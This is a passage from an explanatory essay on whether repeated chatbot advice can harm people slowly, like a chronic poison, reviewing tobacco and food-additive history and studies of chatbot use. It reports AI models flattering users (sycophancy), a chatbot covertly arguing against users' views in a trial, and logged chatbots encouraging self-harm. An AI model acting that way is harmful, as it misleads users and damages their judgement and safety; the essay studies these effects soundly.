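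Some of the doubters were serious scientists. The statistician R. A. Fisher, who also advised the industry, suggested that a gene might make people both want to smoke and develop lung cancer. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues showed how much this would require. Suppose that a gene multiplies the risk of lung cancer by *b*, and that a share *p*₁ of smokers and a smaller share *p*₀ of non-smokers carry it. If smoking itself does nothing, the risk of smokers relative to non-smokers is:

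(1 + *p*₁(*b* − 1)) / (1 + *p*₀(*b* − 1))

This never exceeds *p*₁/*p*₀, however large *b* is. Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, so the gene would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers, and nobody had found anything like that. The same argument helps little with a product that raises the risk of a common disease by 10%, because a hidden difference of only 10% between users and non-users could be enough to explain the increase. Organised doubt is therefore hardest to answer when a slow harm is a small increase in a common disease, which is also the kind most difficult to detect.

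In 1962 the US Surgeon General set up a committee of ten experts. He let the tobacco industry object to candidates and left out anyone who had already taken a public position. In January 1964 the committee concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. By then Americans were smoking more than ever, with consumption rising from about 3,500 cigarettes per adult in 1954 to over 4,300 in 1963. Cigarette packets carried warnings from 1966.

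It is hard to say how much of those 14 years the campaign added. Nicotine is addictive, many doctors smoked, and governments earned a lot from tobacco taxes, so progress would have been slow anyway. But others found the method useful enough to adopt. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner describe companies that recruited respected scientists, media experts and politicians to speak up whenever someone linked their products to a hazard.

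### Brominated vegetable oil and permission that lasted

Brominated vegetable oil (BVO) is vegetable oil with added bromine, the element that forms bromide. Soft-drink makers used it to keep citrus flavouring evenly mixed. In 1970 the FDA removed BVO from its list of ingredients recognised as safe, but issued an interim rule that let companies keep using it during further research. Daily Intake (2024), a food-law blog, reports that the FDA originally gave this permission for three years, then extended it indefinitely.

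In November 2023, a month after California passed its own ban, the FDA proposed to revoke permission to use brominated vegetable oil (BVO) in food. It published the final rule on 3 July 2024. The rule took effect on 2 August, and the FDA gave companies another year to comply. Britain had banned BVO in 1970, India in 1990, the European Union in 2008 and Japan in 2010 (Vanaik, 2024, *US FDA to ban use of brominated vegetable oil in food, soda*).

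The study that prompted the American ban lasted 90 days and found thyroid damage in rats, as Food Safety Magazine's *BVO No Longer Authorized for Food Use by FDA* (2024) explains. A study of that length would have fitted easily into the original three years. In *Revocation of Authorization for Use of Brominated Vegetable Oil in Food* (2024), the FDA estimated that the ban would cost only about $40,000 a year, partly because companies were already phasing BVO out.

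The interim rule most likely caused the delay because it gave nobody an urgent reason to settle whether BVO was safe. BVO stayed legal while the question was open, so its makers had little to gain from answering it, and the FDA had more pressing work. Strictly, most of those 54 years belong to the second stage of the recognition lag, because the delay was in establishing whether the small amounts in soft drinks were injuring people.

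### Collingridge's dilemma

Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, argued that harmful technologies are hard to control for a more general reason. People can easily change a technology at the beginning, but they do not yet know its effects. By the time they do, the economy and people's habits depend on it, so it is hard to change. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, adds that groups with an interest in keeping the technology form around it and obstruct later control.

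Cigarettes fit this account well. By 1950 they supported farmers, factories, advertisers and tax offices, and tens of millions of people were addicted. Rofecoxib fits less well, because Merck could withdraw a drug with billions of dollars in sales within weeks of a trial result, and patients had other painkillers. BVO hardly fits, since replacing it was cheap. Even a product that isn't entrenched can stay on sale for decades if nobody has a strong reason to decide whether it should.

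Regulators can also have their own reasons to wait. Hansen and Tickner point out that an agency that acknowledges a harm may be asked why it did not act earlier.

Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem. He wanted people to choose technologies and policies that they could correct cheaply once they discovered a mistake.

### The case against acting early

The early warnings about rofecoxib and tobacco were right. People remember such cases, which makes early action look easier than it is. Suppose a regulator receives 1,000 early warnings, of which 50 concern real harms. A historian who studies the 50 harmful products will find a neglected warning every time, and may conclude that the regulator should have acted on all such warnings. Doing so would also have removed 950 harmless products.

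Nobody knows the true proportion, partly because researchers rarely follow up warnings. Onakpoya and colleagues cite a check on 63 suspected drug reactions that five medical journals reported in 1997. The check found that nobody had investigated 52 of them in any further detail.

Mistaken alarms can deprive people of useful products. Bendectin was a medicine for morning sickness, which many women had earlier taken thalidomide to relieve. Its American maker stopped selling it in 1983 because of lawsuits over birth defects, although large studies did not show that it caused any. Pregnant women in the United States then went 30 years without an approved version, until the FDA approved the same combination of ingredients again in 2013.

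Precautions can also injure people directly. In 1976, after an outbreak of swine flu at an army base, the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population. About 40 million people received the vaccine, but the epidemic never came. By mid-December officials had received reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal. Hansen and Tickner put the rate at one case per 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million among the unvaccinated.

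Their chapter belongs to the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a series about hazards that governments were slow to address. The first volume included no false alarms because its editors asked industry for examples and found none suitable. The chapter updates a count first published in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). The researchers collected 88 cases that critics had described as over-regulation, mostly from a few books and websites, and checked each against reviews by scientific bodies. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had regulated the suspected risk and scientists later had at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist.

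| Category | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 |
| No government regulated it | 11 |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing the risk would create another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The four false alarms were the swine flu programme, the American cancer warning on saccharin, the FDA's reluctance to allow food irradiation, and the planting of extra maize in 1971 to guard against a crop disease that did less damage than expected. Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced.

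The count is too weak to support that conclusion. Cox (2007) objected in *Regulatory False Positives* that the criteria labelled many highly uncertain risks as real, for example by treating disputed statistical associations as proven causes. The definition also excludes alarms on which no government acted. Bendectin is one of the 11 unregulated cases, so its disappearance does not count as a harm from false alarms. The fall in British vaccination after the measles-mumps-rubella (MMR) scare does not count either.

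The Scientific Alliance, an advocacy group, made a similar complaint about the definition in an article on Cambridge Network and called the whole volume political. But it wrongly said that the chapter leaves open whether the MMR vaccine is dangerous. Hansen and Tickner classed the concern about the vaccine as an unregulated alarm and cited large studies that found no link with autism.

Even if every classification were right, the count could not be used to estimate how often precaution goes wrong, because the 32 unsettled cases could change the result in either direction and the sample contains only measures that somebody had chosen to attack. The review does show that critics of precaution often chose poor examples, since at least some of the dangers they dismissed, such as lung cancer from second-hand smoke, were real.

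Hansen and Tickner also argue that governments can correct false alarms quickly. That was true of swine flu, but saccharin carried a cancer warning in the United States from 1977 until 2000.

### How much proof to require

A regulator who waits for proof will leave some harmful products on sale, and one who acts on suspicion will remove some harmless ones. The economist Talbot Page proposed in 1978 that regulators should weigh the cost of each mistake by its probability, as the National Academies' *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management* explains. Let *p* be the probability that the product is harmful, *L* the cost of leaving a harmful product alone, and *C* the cost of restricting a harmless one. Restriction is the better choice when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or:

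*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

If restricting a harmless product is as bad as failing to restrict a harmful one, the regulator should act once harm is more likely than not. If missing a real harm is nine times as bad, a 10% probability of harm is enough.

Severe and permanent injuries increase *L*, so weaker evidence justifies action against a drug that may blind people, as clioquinol did, than against one that may cause a passing rash. It also matters whether the restriction can be reversed, because a temporary suspension does less harm than a permanent ban if the product turns out to be safe. Onakpoya and colleagues recommend that regulators consider suspensions while investigations continue.

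Good substitutes reduce *C*, and the right decision can differ between users of the same product. The same evidence about bromide could have justified ending shop sales while letting specialists prescribe it for severe epilepsy, which had few other treatments in 1877. But a substitute has to be safer. Methapyrilene replaced bromide in American sedatives and was later found to cause cancer in animals.

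Doubling the number of users may not change the threshold, because it doubles both the possible injuries and the number of people who would lose a useful product. The threshold falls as the number of users grows if part of *C* is a fixed cost, such as changing a recipe, which is the same for a thousand customers as for a million. Having more users also makes research more urgent, because a study costs about the same however many people its result could protect.

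Page thought that for many environmental risks, reasonable doubt about safety should be enough to justify action. The National Academies warn that this can backfire if regulators have too few resources to pursue every suspicion, or if removing one hazard creates another. They add that a limit is usually easier to justify than a ban, because a ban also eliminates the most valuable uses.

By this standard, regulators could have restricted rofecoxib in 2001 to patients at high risk of stomach bleeding and low risk of heart attack, without waiting for proof that it was too dangerous for everyone. Restricting BVO would have required even less evidence, because its only benefit was keeping soft drinks evenly mixed. If the FDA had let its permission lapse after three years unless manufacturers showed that BVO was safe, they would have had a reason to do the research.

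## Whether repeated advice can be compared with a chronic poison

The argument for comparing repeated AI advice with a slow poison has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People recognise a harm late when each exposure looks harmless, the effects build up, the result resembles common troubles, and nobody follows users over time.
2. Repeated AI advice has these four features.
3. So people will recognise its harms late, if it has any, unless someone takes special measures to find them.

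The conclusion is only about detecting harm. It leaves open whether AI advice harms anyone, so someone who thinks chatbots do mostly good could accept it.

The first premise generalises from cases such as bromide, clioquinol and mercury teething powders. Investigators eventually identified the cause of harm in all of these cases, so they don't show how often a product with the four features turns out to be harmless. The features also fit many things besides chatbots. For example, a friend who always takes your side could sway you for years without anyone monitoring it. Chatbots differ mainly in scale, because one company supplies the same adviser to millions of people, and a small bias could affect many of them at once.

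The second premise is more doubtful, and each of its parts needs testing separately.

### Accumulative risk and "trajectory neglect"

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways in which AI might cause human extinction or irreversible decline. In the decisive version, the catastrophe is abrupt, for example when a superintelligent system pursues a destructive goal. In the accumulative version, smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and job losses weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse.

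Kasirzadeh's subject is civilisation, and her main illustration is an imagined world in 2040, so the paper is not evidence about individual users. The mechanism she describes also differs from bromide's, because different harms make one another worse. But her account and the bromide case both show how a disaster can develop without any single event serious enough to cause alarm.

In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) apply this idea to the everyday use of AI. They argue that safety assessments suffer from "trajectory neglect", meaning that they underestimate harms that depend on a history of use because they concentrate on vivid catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents. Anyone can copy and inspect a dangerous answer, but a gradual loss of confidence in one's own judgement leaves no record as clear. It is also uncertain whether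 an assistant caused the harm, because people who are already isolated may use one more. To measure a change in a person, researchers must first choose an outcome, a baseline and a length of follow-up.

The thesis is right that testers who find no unacceptable answer in a sample cannot conclude that a system is safe for months of use. A chemist who tested one pinch of sodium bromide could not conclude that it was safe to take for months either.

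Li and colleagues take their examples from social media, where every post may be acceptable while the feed as a whole is not. One study they cite found that people who received positive feedback for expressing moral outrage were more likely to express it again. Another found that social media use was associated with better well-being in some adolescents, worse well-being in others, and little or no difference in the rest. They caution that such findings suggest what to look for in chatbots but do not prove that chatbots have the same effects. They also describe their main example, a person who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that others cannot be trusted, as an illustration, not evidence.

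### What would count as a dose

Messages and hours are easy to count, but they can be misleading measures of dose. Someone may send a hundred messages about spreadsheets and one about whether to leave her husband. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a chatbot that covertly argued against users' views on a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. It raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, so a count of all conversations would have overstated the dose about thirtyfold.

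If the worry is that people lose skills, the number of decisions or tasks they delegate is a better measure than the time they spend with a chatbot. Someone who has a chatbot write every difficult email gets less practice than someone who asks it to criticise her drafts, even if the second person spends longer talking to it.

If the worry is distorted beliefs, the degree of agreement matters more. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports sycophantic behaviour in 25% of conversations in which people asked its chatbot, Claude, for relationship guidance. If each conversation has an independent 25% chance of being sycophantic, someone who has one a week for 12 weeks can expect three sycophantic conversations, and the chance of at least one is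 1 − 0.75^12, or 97%.

But one person's conversations are not independent. Across all kinds of guidance, Anthropic found sycophancy in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back and 9% of those where the user did not. A user who often pushes back might therefore get sycophantic answers nearly every week, while another might almost never get them. A rate of 25% could mean that a quarter of users always get such answers or that all users get them a quarter of the time. Any harm that builds up would be concentrated in far fewer people in the first case.

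Researchers can also set a dose themselves. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) found a pattern in a model's internal activity that made it seek a relationship with the user. They made five versions of the model by adding the pattern at full or half strength, subtracting it at full or half strength, or leaving it out. About 2,000 people each talked to one version for four weeks. Users became most attached when the pattern was added at half strength, perhaps because they found the extreme friendliness of the full-strength version off-putting. Bromide is more poisonous at higher doses, but a company that halved the dose of a trait like this one could make users more attached.

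### What lasts between conversations

*Boosting metacognition in entangled human-AI interaction to navigate cognitive-behavioral drift* (2026) uses "drift" for a gradual, often unnoticed shift in how someone thinks or behaves after repeated use of AI. Drift can build up only if something lasts from one conversation to the next, such as a belief, a habit, a lost skill or the system's record of the user.

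Researchers have measured how fast some beliefs fade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that 36% to 42% of a conversation's effect on political opinions remained after one month. If opinions faded at a constant rate, as bromide does, their half-life would be about three weeks. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 on a 100-point scale when people were questioned again 5 to 10 months later. A three-week half-life would have left less than 1% of the effect, but about a seventh remained. Using the median follow-up of 10 months, the half-life would be about 16 weeks. The two studies used different models and issues, so the comparison is rough, but part of the effect seems to fade within weeks while the rest lasts much longer.

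The evidence on skills covers short periods. In one experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who had just lost AI help solved 76% of the remaining reading problems, compared with 89% for people who had never had it. This after-effect was measured within one session and may be temporary. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), a four-week study, found that people judged misinformation more accurately with a chatbot's help, but their unaided accuracy declined.

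The lasting effects of repeated advice may be mostly in the user, although the system's memory looks like the closest counterpart to body burden because it grows with use and can be cleared. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. They felt closer to it each day, at about the same rate whether or not it remembered earlier conversations. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) found that users felt increasingly understood over three weeks, even though the chat history was erased after every conversation. Deleting a chatbot's memory might therefore leave much of the chatbot's effect in place, although a record built up over years could matter more than one built up over five days.

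### A weekly question about a marriage

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot every Sunday about her husband, who has become distant. In the first week, he has forgotten a dinner they planned. The chatbot answers that it is reasonable to feel hurt, and that people withdrawing from a relationship often forget plans. In the third week, he has snapped at her, and the chatbot suggests that she ask him to speak to her with respect. In the sixth week, she asks whether she expects too much, and it replies that wanting a spouse's attention is normal.

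A marriage counsellor would probably approve of each of these answers on its own. But none of them includes a question about how the husband sees things, or mentions that his new second job may be wearing him out. By the tenth week she has stopped telling him about her day. He talks less in return, and on Sunday she reports that too.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show that this could happen even if every statement is true and the user reasons perfectly from what she is told. In a simplified version applied to the marriage, the chatbot has two true points it could make each week, such as that overwork makes people forgetful or that couples who stop making plans often separate. The husband does still care, so each point has a 60% chance of suggesting that he cares and a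 40% chance of suggesting that he does not. The woman starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that he cares, and every week she tells the chatbot she suspects he does not. An impartial chatbot picks one of the two points at random, but a sycophantic one picks a point that supports her suspicion whenever it has one.

At least one of the two points supports her suspicion with probability 1 − 0.6², or 64%. She therefore hears such a point in 64% of weeks from the sycophantic chatbot and 40% from the impartial one. She assumes that the chatbot chooses at random, so each supporting point multiplies her odds that he does not care by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each opposing point divides them by 1.5. With an average run of points, her odds after *n* weeks are:

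- 1.5^((0.64 − 0.36)*n*) with the sycophantic chatbot
- 1.5^((0.40 − 0.60)*n*) with the impartial one

After 26 weeks with a sycophantic chatbot, she is 95% sure that he does not care, compared with 11% with an impartial one. A fact-checker would find no errors in either chatbot's log.

The model assumes that she never forgets anything. If the effect of each answer on the logarithm of her odds fades instead, the accumulation formula for bromide applies. The half-lives from the persuasion studies give a rough idea of the difference this makes:

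| Half-life of each answer's effect | Her suspicion after 26 weeks, impartial chatbot | Sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| No fading | 11% | 95% |
| 16 weeks | 22% | 86% |
| 3 weeks | 40% | 63% |

If the effect of each conversation fades quickly, her suspicion levels off well short of conviction. But the half-lives come from single conversations about politics, and a worry about one's own marriage may fade more slowly because daily life keeps bringing it to mind.

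The example also assumes that she voices the same suspicion every week. In the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, users can voice either view, with a probability that depends on how strongly they hold it. The same sycophantic chatbot then leads some users to a false belief and others to the truth.

Evidence from real users is mixed. Ibrahim and colleagues found that one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make people put more blame on the other person in a conflict. A slow effect could still exist, since an average week in the model raises her suspicion only from 50% to 53%, but the result is equally compatible with no effect. Velez and colleagues provide more direct evidence against build-up. They saw no clear growth in persuasion over eight weeks, and the users who gave the chatbot the most chances to make its arguments were no more persuaded than the others. But 40% of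 the users assigned to the covert chatbot never encountered its arguments, and the rest had not asked for them. The result is therefore stronger evidence against build-up from passing remarks than against build-up from advice that someone seeks every week.

### Thresholds and recovery

The threshold for bromide is a level in the blood, while the threshold for advice would often be the point at which someone acts. The woman may do little differently when she is 60% sure of her suspicion, but at 90% she may call a lawyer. Chandra and colleagues set their threshold at 99% confidence. Any such figure is partly arbitrary, because people differ and will act on weaker evidence when less is at stake.

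Recovery depends on what has changed. If a woman stops asking a chatbot about her marriage, any suspicion its advice caused may fade over weeks or months, much as bromide leaves the body. A lost skill may need practice to return, and a divorce may be as permanent as the blindness that clioquinol caused. It would also be hard to tell whether stopping had helped, because she might have stopped when the marriage improved, or started confiding in a friend who made her feel better.

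### Common troubles and missing follow-up

Separation, loneliness and quarrels have many causes, so nobody could tell from a single divorce whether a chatbot had contributed to it. But a common outcome is easier to study in large groups than a rare one. If 2% of married users separated each year, investigators would expect 400 separations among 20,000 users, and a 10% increase, or 40 more separations, would be two standard deviations above that number. Studying the rarer illness in the earlier example required about 1.3 million users.

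It is hard to know how many separations to expect, because people who ask a chatbot about their marriage are probably more likely to separate anyway.

The claim that nobody follows users is the weakest part of the second premise. Between December 2025 and November 2026, Kirk et al., Ibrahim et al., Akbulut et al. and Velez et al. published randomised trials that followed chatbot users for five days to eight weeks. Researchers from the British government's AI Security Institute worked on two of these trials, and Google DeepMind ran another. The Colorado blood survey came more than 70 years after bromide was introduced. "Neglect" is therefore too strong a word for effects that appear within weeks, though it is fairer for effects that take years, as the cancers from oestrogen did.

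### How conversations differ from chemicals

Harm from advice should in some ways be easier to find and stop than harm from a chronic poison, because chatbot companies often hold an exact record of what each user received. But Anthropic points out that transcripts do not show how people acted afterwards. Doctors treating bromism had the opposite problem, since they could see the illness but often did not know the dose.

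A company can also replace a model for all its users in a day, whereas old stock of a physical product can remain in people's homes. In stress tests on relationship guidance, Anthropic found half as much sycophancy in Claude Opus 4.7 as in Opus 4.6, although it could not say how much of the improvement came from the new training data.

Later advice can also correct earlier advice. For example, the chatbot could ask in the eleventh week how the husband is coping with two jobs. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports that a chatbot that supplied facts and counterarguments reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by 11.6 points, compared with 3.8 points for one that gave no facts. If bad advice can build up, so can good advice, and a limit on use would reduce both. Users can also learn to distrust flattery, whereas learning does not help the body excrete bromide faster. In the simulations by Chandra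 and colleagues, users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic formed false beliefs less often, though they still formed some.

Other differences make harm from advice harder to detect. Sodium bromide was the same substance in 1857 and 2025, but someone who uses one chatbot for a year may talk to several models. Replacing a model quickly protects users but also shortens any study of it. Suppose a model raises the risk of some outcome by 10% but accounts for only a quarter of the use in a long study. If the effect is proportional to use, the measured increase is only 2.5%, and investigators need 16 times as many users to detect it.

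Answers also vary from person to person, partly because users influence them. Unlike people who take the same tablet, people who complain to a chatbot about their spouses will each have a different conversation. If the users who push back hardest get the most agreement and also have the most troubled marriages, those with the highest dose of agreement will have the worst outcomes even if the advice has no effect.

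Repeated advice has no equivalent of a blood test for poison, so researchers depend largely on what users report about themselves. A user whose judgement has shifted gradually may not have noticed.

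## What the evidence shows about repeated AI advice

Estimates of how many people ask chatbots for advice depend on what researchers count. In Anthropic's 2026 analysis of a million conversations with Claude, about 6% were requests for personal advice. Of these, 27% concerned health and wellness, 26% careers, 12% relationships and 11% money, according to the University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice*. Health and wellness advice made up about 1.6% of all the conversations.

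Surveys of people give higher figures, because someone who asks for code every day and for advice once a month still counts as an advice seeker. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) estimate in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* that up to 20% of users regularly ask for personal advice. Ibrahim and colleagues estimate that 12% of American teenagers and over 20% of young adults turn to chatbots for personal support. When Kirk and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 British adults, a third said they had turned to AI for company, social contact or emotional support in the previous year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. The weekly and daily users matter most here, because slow harm needs repeated exposure.

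Many of the experiments on AI advice involve only one conversation, so they can show that advice has an effect but not whether the effect builds up. To test that, researchers have to assign people at random to different kinds of advice, keep them talking to the AI for weeks, and see whether the difference between the groups grows. If the difference appears in the first week and then stays the same size, the effect has lasted but has not built up.

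### Beliefs about oneself and others

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) first measured how often 11 AI models take the user's side. It used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and other members vote on who was in the wrong. The voters had blamed the writer of every post, but on average the models told the writers of 51% of the posts that they were not at fault.

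Two experiments followed. In the first, 804 people read about a conflict and an AI response to it, then answered questions as if they were the person involved. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half of the chatbots were sycophantic. Afterwards, people who had talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends, than those who had talked to the other version. They also trusted the chatbot more and were keener to use it again.

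This is good evidence that a single conversation can change how people judge a quarrel. But the experiments compared two chatbots and had no group without advice, so part of the gap may come from the non-sycophantic chatbot talking people out of a view they already held. That could explain why one sycophantic conversation did not increase blame of the other person in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, where the comparison chatbot stayed neutral. In Cheng and colleagues' first experiment, the comparison response sided with the voters against the user.

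Stated intentions may also change more easily than behaviour. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people to make a donation decision with real consequences after discussing it with a chatbot or another person, or without discussing it with anyone. Participants found the chatbots more rational, trustworthy, convincing and sycophantic than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the three groups. Since human advice made no difference either, conversation of any kind may have little effect on this decision.

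All of these experiments tested a single exposure. The best test of whether flattery gradually makes people surer of themselves is a three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues. They assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot, and those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it every other day. How certain people felt after each conversation stayed flat or fell slightly over the trial, when it should have risen if conviction built up. By the end, users of the sycophantic chatbot were no less intellectually humble than users of the neutral one, and did not rate themselves more favourably against the average person.

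The result is evidence against people generally becoming more sure of themselves over three weeks. It is weaker evidence about someone who returns to the same worry every time, like the woman in the earlier example who was suspicious of her husband, because participants could choose from 16 topics.

Kirk and colleagues did find one belief that changed more after repeated use. After four weeks, people who had talked to the relationship-seeking versions of their model believed more strongly that AI is conscious than people who had talked to the relationship-avoiding versions, by about five points out of 100. In a parallel trial in which 1,506 people had only one conversation, the difference was less than one point and compatible with zero. The effect may build up with repeated use, but the timing of the surveys could also explain the gap. People in the parallel trial took their final survey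 a month after their only conversation, when a one-off effect could have faded, while the daily users had only just stopped.

### What transcripts show

Experiments use volunteers and ordinary problems, so they can easily miss rare and severe cases. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for such cases among 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. The researchers used AI models to classify the conversations and checked the classifications against human ratings.

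The researchers found severe potential for "reality distortion" in 0.076% of conversations (about 1,140), for example where Claude confirmed a user's belief in a plot against them. Another measure found that 0.048% (about 720) showed signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted view, such as acting on a conspiracy theory. The researchers consider the second figure a lower bound because people seldom return to a chatbot to report what they did.

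The low overall rates partly reflect how many people use Claude for programming. Software development made up about 40% of conversations, and fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Among conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8% did. Users also gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with this potential than to others, so a company that trained its models on immediate approval could make the problem worse.

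The study does not test whether effects accumulate over repeated conversations, because Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately to protect users' privacy. The 1,140 conversations could have come from 1,140 people or from far fewer who had several each. Among conversations that users rated, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the kind of people who leave ratings may also have changed.

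In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) followed 19 people through their chat logs, which contained 391,562 messages. All 19 people or their families had reported psychological harm. Many came from a support group, and some had appeared in news stories. Some had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with a chatbot over a few months. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages contained sycophancy, and 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking.

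Without logs from heavy users who came to no harm, we cannot tell whether 70% is unusual. The definition of sycophancy was also broad, and included showing understanding by summarising what a user had said, which counsellors do too. Moore and colleagues found that conversations went on more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. Romantic messages may prolong conversations, or people already absorbed in a chatbot may both write more and fall in love with it.

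Some failures in these logs are clear without a comparison group. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages, and the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in only 56% of these cases. In about 10%, it encouraged or assisted self-harm. But even one such answer is dangerous, so this is evidence of acute harm more than of slow harm.

### The 185 reports

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analyses the largest collection of suspected cases, 185 reports that the Human Line Project, a support group, gathered through its website between August 2025 and February 2026. Users wrote 95 of the reports, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote the remaining 90. The consequences included broken relationships (33%), lost jobs (17%) and, in four reports, death by suicide.

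Although the reports are often described as cases of delusion, the clinicians who read them found clear descriptions of delusional beliefs in only 102. Even that number is uncertain. Before a third clinician settled their disagreements, pairs of raters agreed on whether delusions were present in 71% of reports, which gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.52. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

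κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The raters agreed on 71% of reports, but chance alone would have produced agreement on about 39%. Corrected for chance, their agreement was (0.71 − 0.39) / (1 − 0.39), or about 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is only moderate. The raters worked from short accounts, which often lacked enough detail to tell a delusion from an odd idea held loosely.

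The median length of chatbot use was 12 months, which Morrin and colleagues take as a hint that risk may emerge with sustained use. This is weak evidence, because only 64 reports gave a length of use, and by late 2025 many people who came to no harm had also used chatbots for a year. To show that long use matters, researchers would need to compare the people in the reports with unharmed users of the same age who started at the same time.

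Most of the dated cases began in the spring and summer of 2025. During that period, the number of users was growing, and OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that it later acknowledged was too sycophantic. Either or both could explain the timing of the cases.

Relatives and others mentioned isolation more often than users did, by 54 percentage points. Users may not have noticed how isolated they had become, or relatives may have reported only the worst cases. Some of these people may also be in Moore and colleagues' study, which obtained logs through the same support group, so the two studies do not independently confirm each other.

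*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a mechanism for such cases: a user's belief shapes the chatbot's replies, which strengthen the belief, which then shapes later replies. The paper reports 300 simulated conversations in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user with some degree of paranoia and another played the chatbot. Paranoia in each raised paranoia in the other. No people took part, so the simulations show how that model behaves but not whether a real user's paranoia would rise in the same way.

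Health records depend less on people coming forward. Moore and colleagues cite a review of psychiatrists' case notes that found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. Patients could be counted without finding a support group or volunteering a report, but only if their psychiatrists learned about the chatbot and recorded it.

Together, the logs, reports and case notes are what drug safety researchers call a signal, meaning evidence that justifies an investigation. Morrin and colleagues claim no more than that. This evidence cannot show how often chatbots cause delusions, or whether a given patient would have fallen ill anyway.

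### Why OpenAI's percentages are not rates of harm

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) contains the most widely quoted figures on this subject. The company estimated that in a given week:

- 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania
- 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent
- 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT

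With 800 million weekly users, the first two figures come to 560,000 and 1.2 million people, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. These totals include everyone who shows signs of distress, whatever the cause, so they don't measure how many people ChatGPT harms each week.

Measuring harm from these shares would require subtracting the background rate, which OpenAI did not estimate. If 0.05% of the same people would have shown signs of psychosis or mania anyway, ChatGPT would account for the other 0.02%, or 160,000 people. If the background rate were 0.07%, ChatGPT would account for none, and at 0.10%, its users would be showing these signs less often than expected. People in crisis may also turn to a chatbot for help, which would raise the share even if the help worked.

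The measurement is uncertain too. OpenAI warns that when a condition is rare, even an accurate test flags many people who do not have it. If 0.05% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, and the system detects 80% of them but wrongly flags 0.03% of everyone else, it would flag 0.07% of users, 43% of them wrongly. If it wrongly flagged 0.06% instead, the reported share would rise to 0.10%, even though the number of users with these signs had not changed.

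The three groups overlap, so adding the percentages together would count some people more than once. A weekly figure also doesn't show how many people are affected in a year. The yearly total could be anywhere from 560,000, if the same people stayed unwell throughout, to 29 million, if a new group appeared every week.

The figures can also miss harm. A user who becomes convinced that his wife is unfaithful may never write anything that resembles a psychiatric emergency. The percentages are useful for showing how many distressed people a model has to answer well, and for detecting sudden changes if the method stays the same, but they don't establish a minimum or maximum for the harm.

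### Wellbeing

Luettgau and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, assigned 2,302 British adults to a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Some discussed a problem with their health, work or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 60% of the control group. More than 60% followed it even when the stakes were high.

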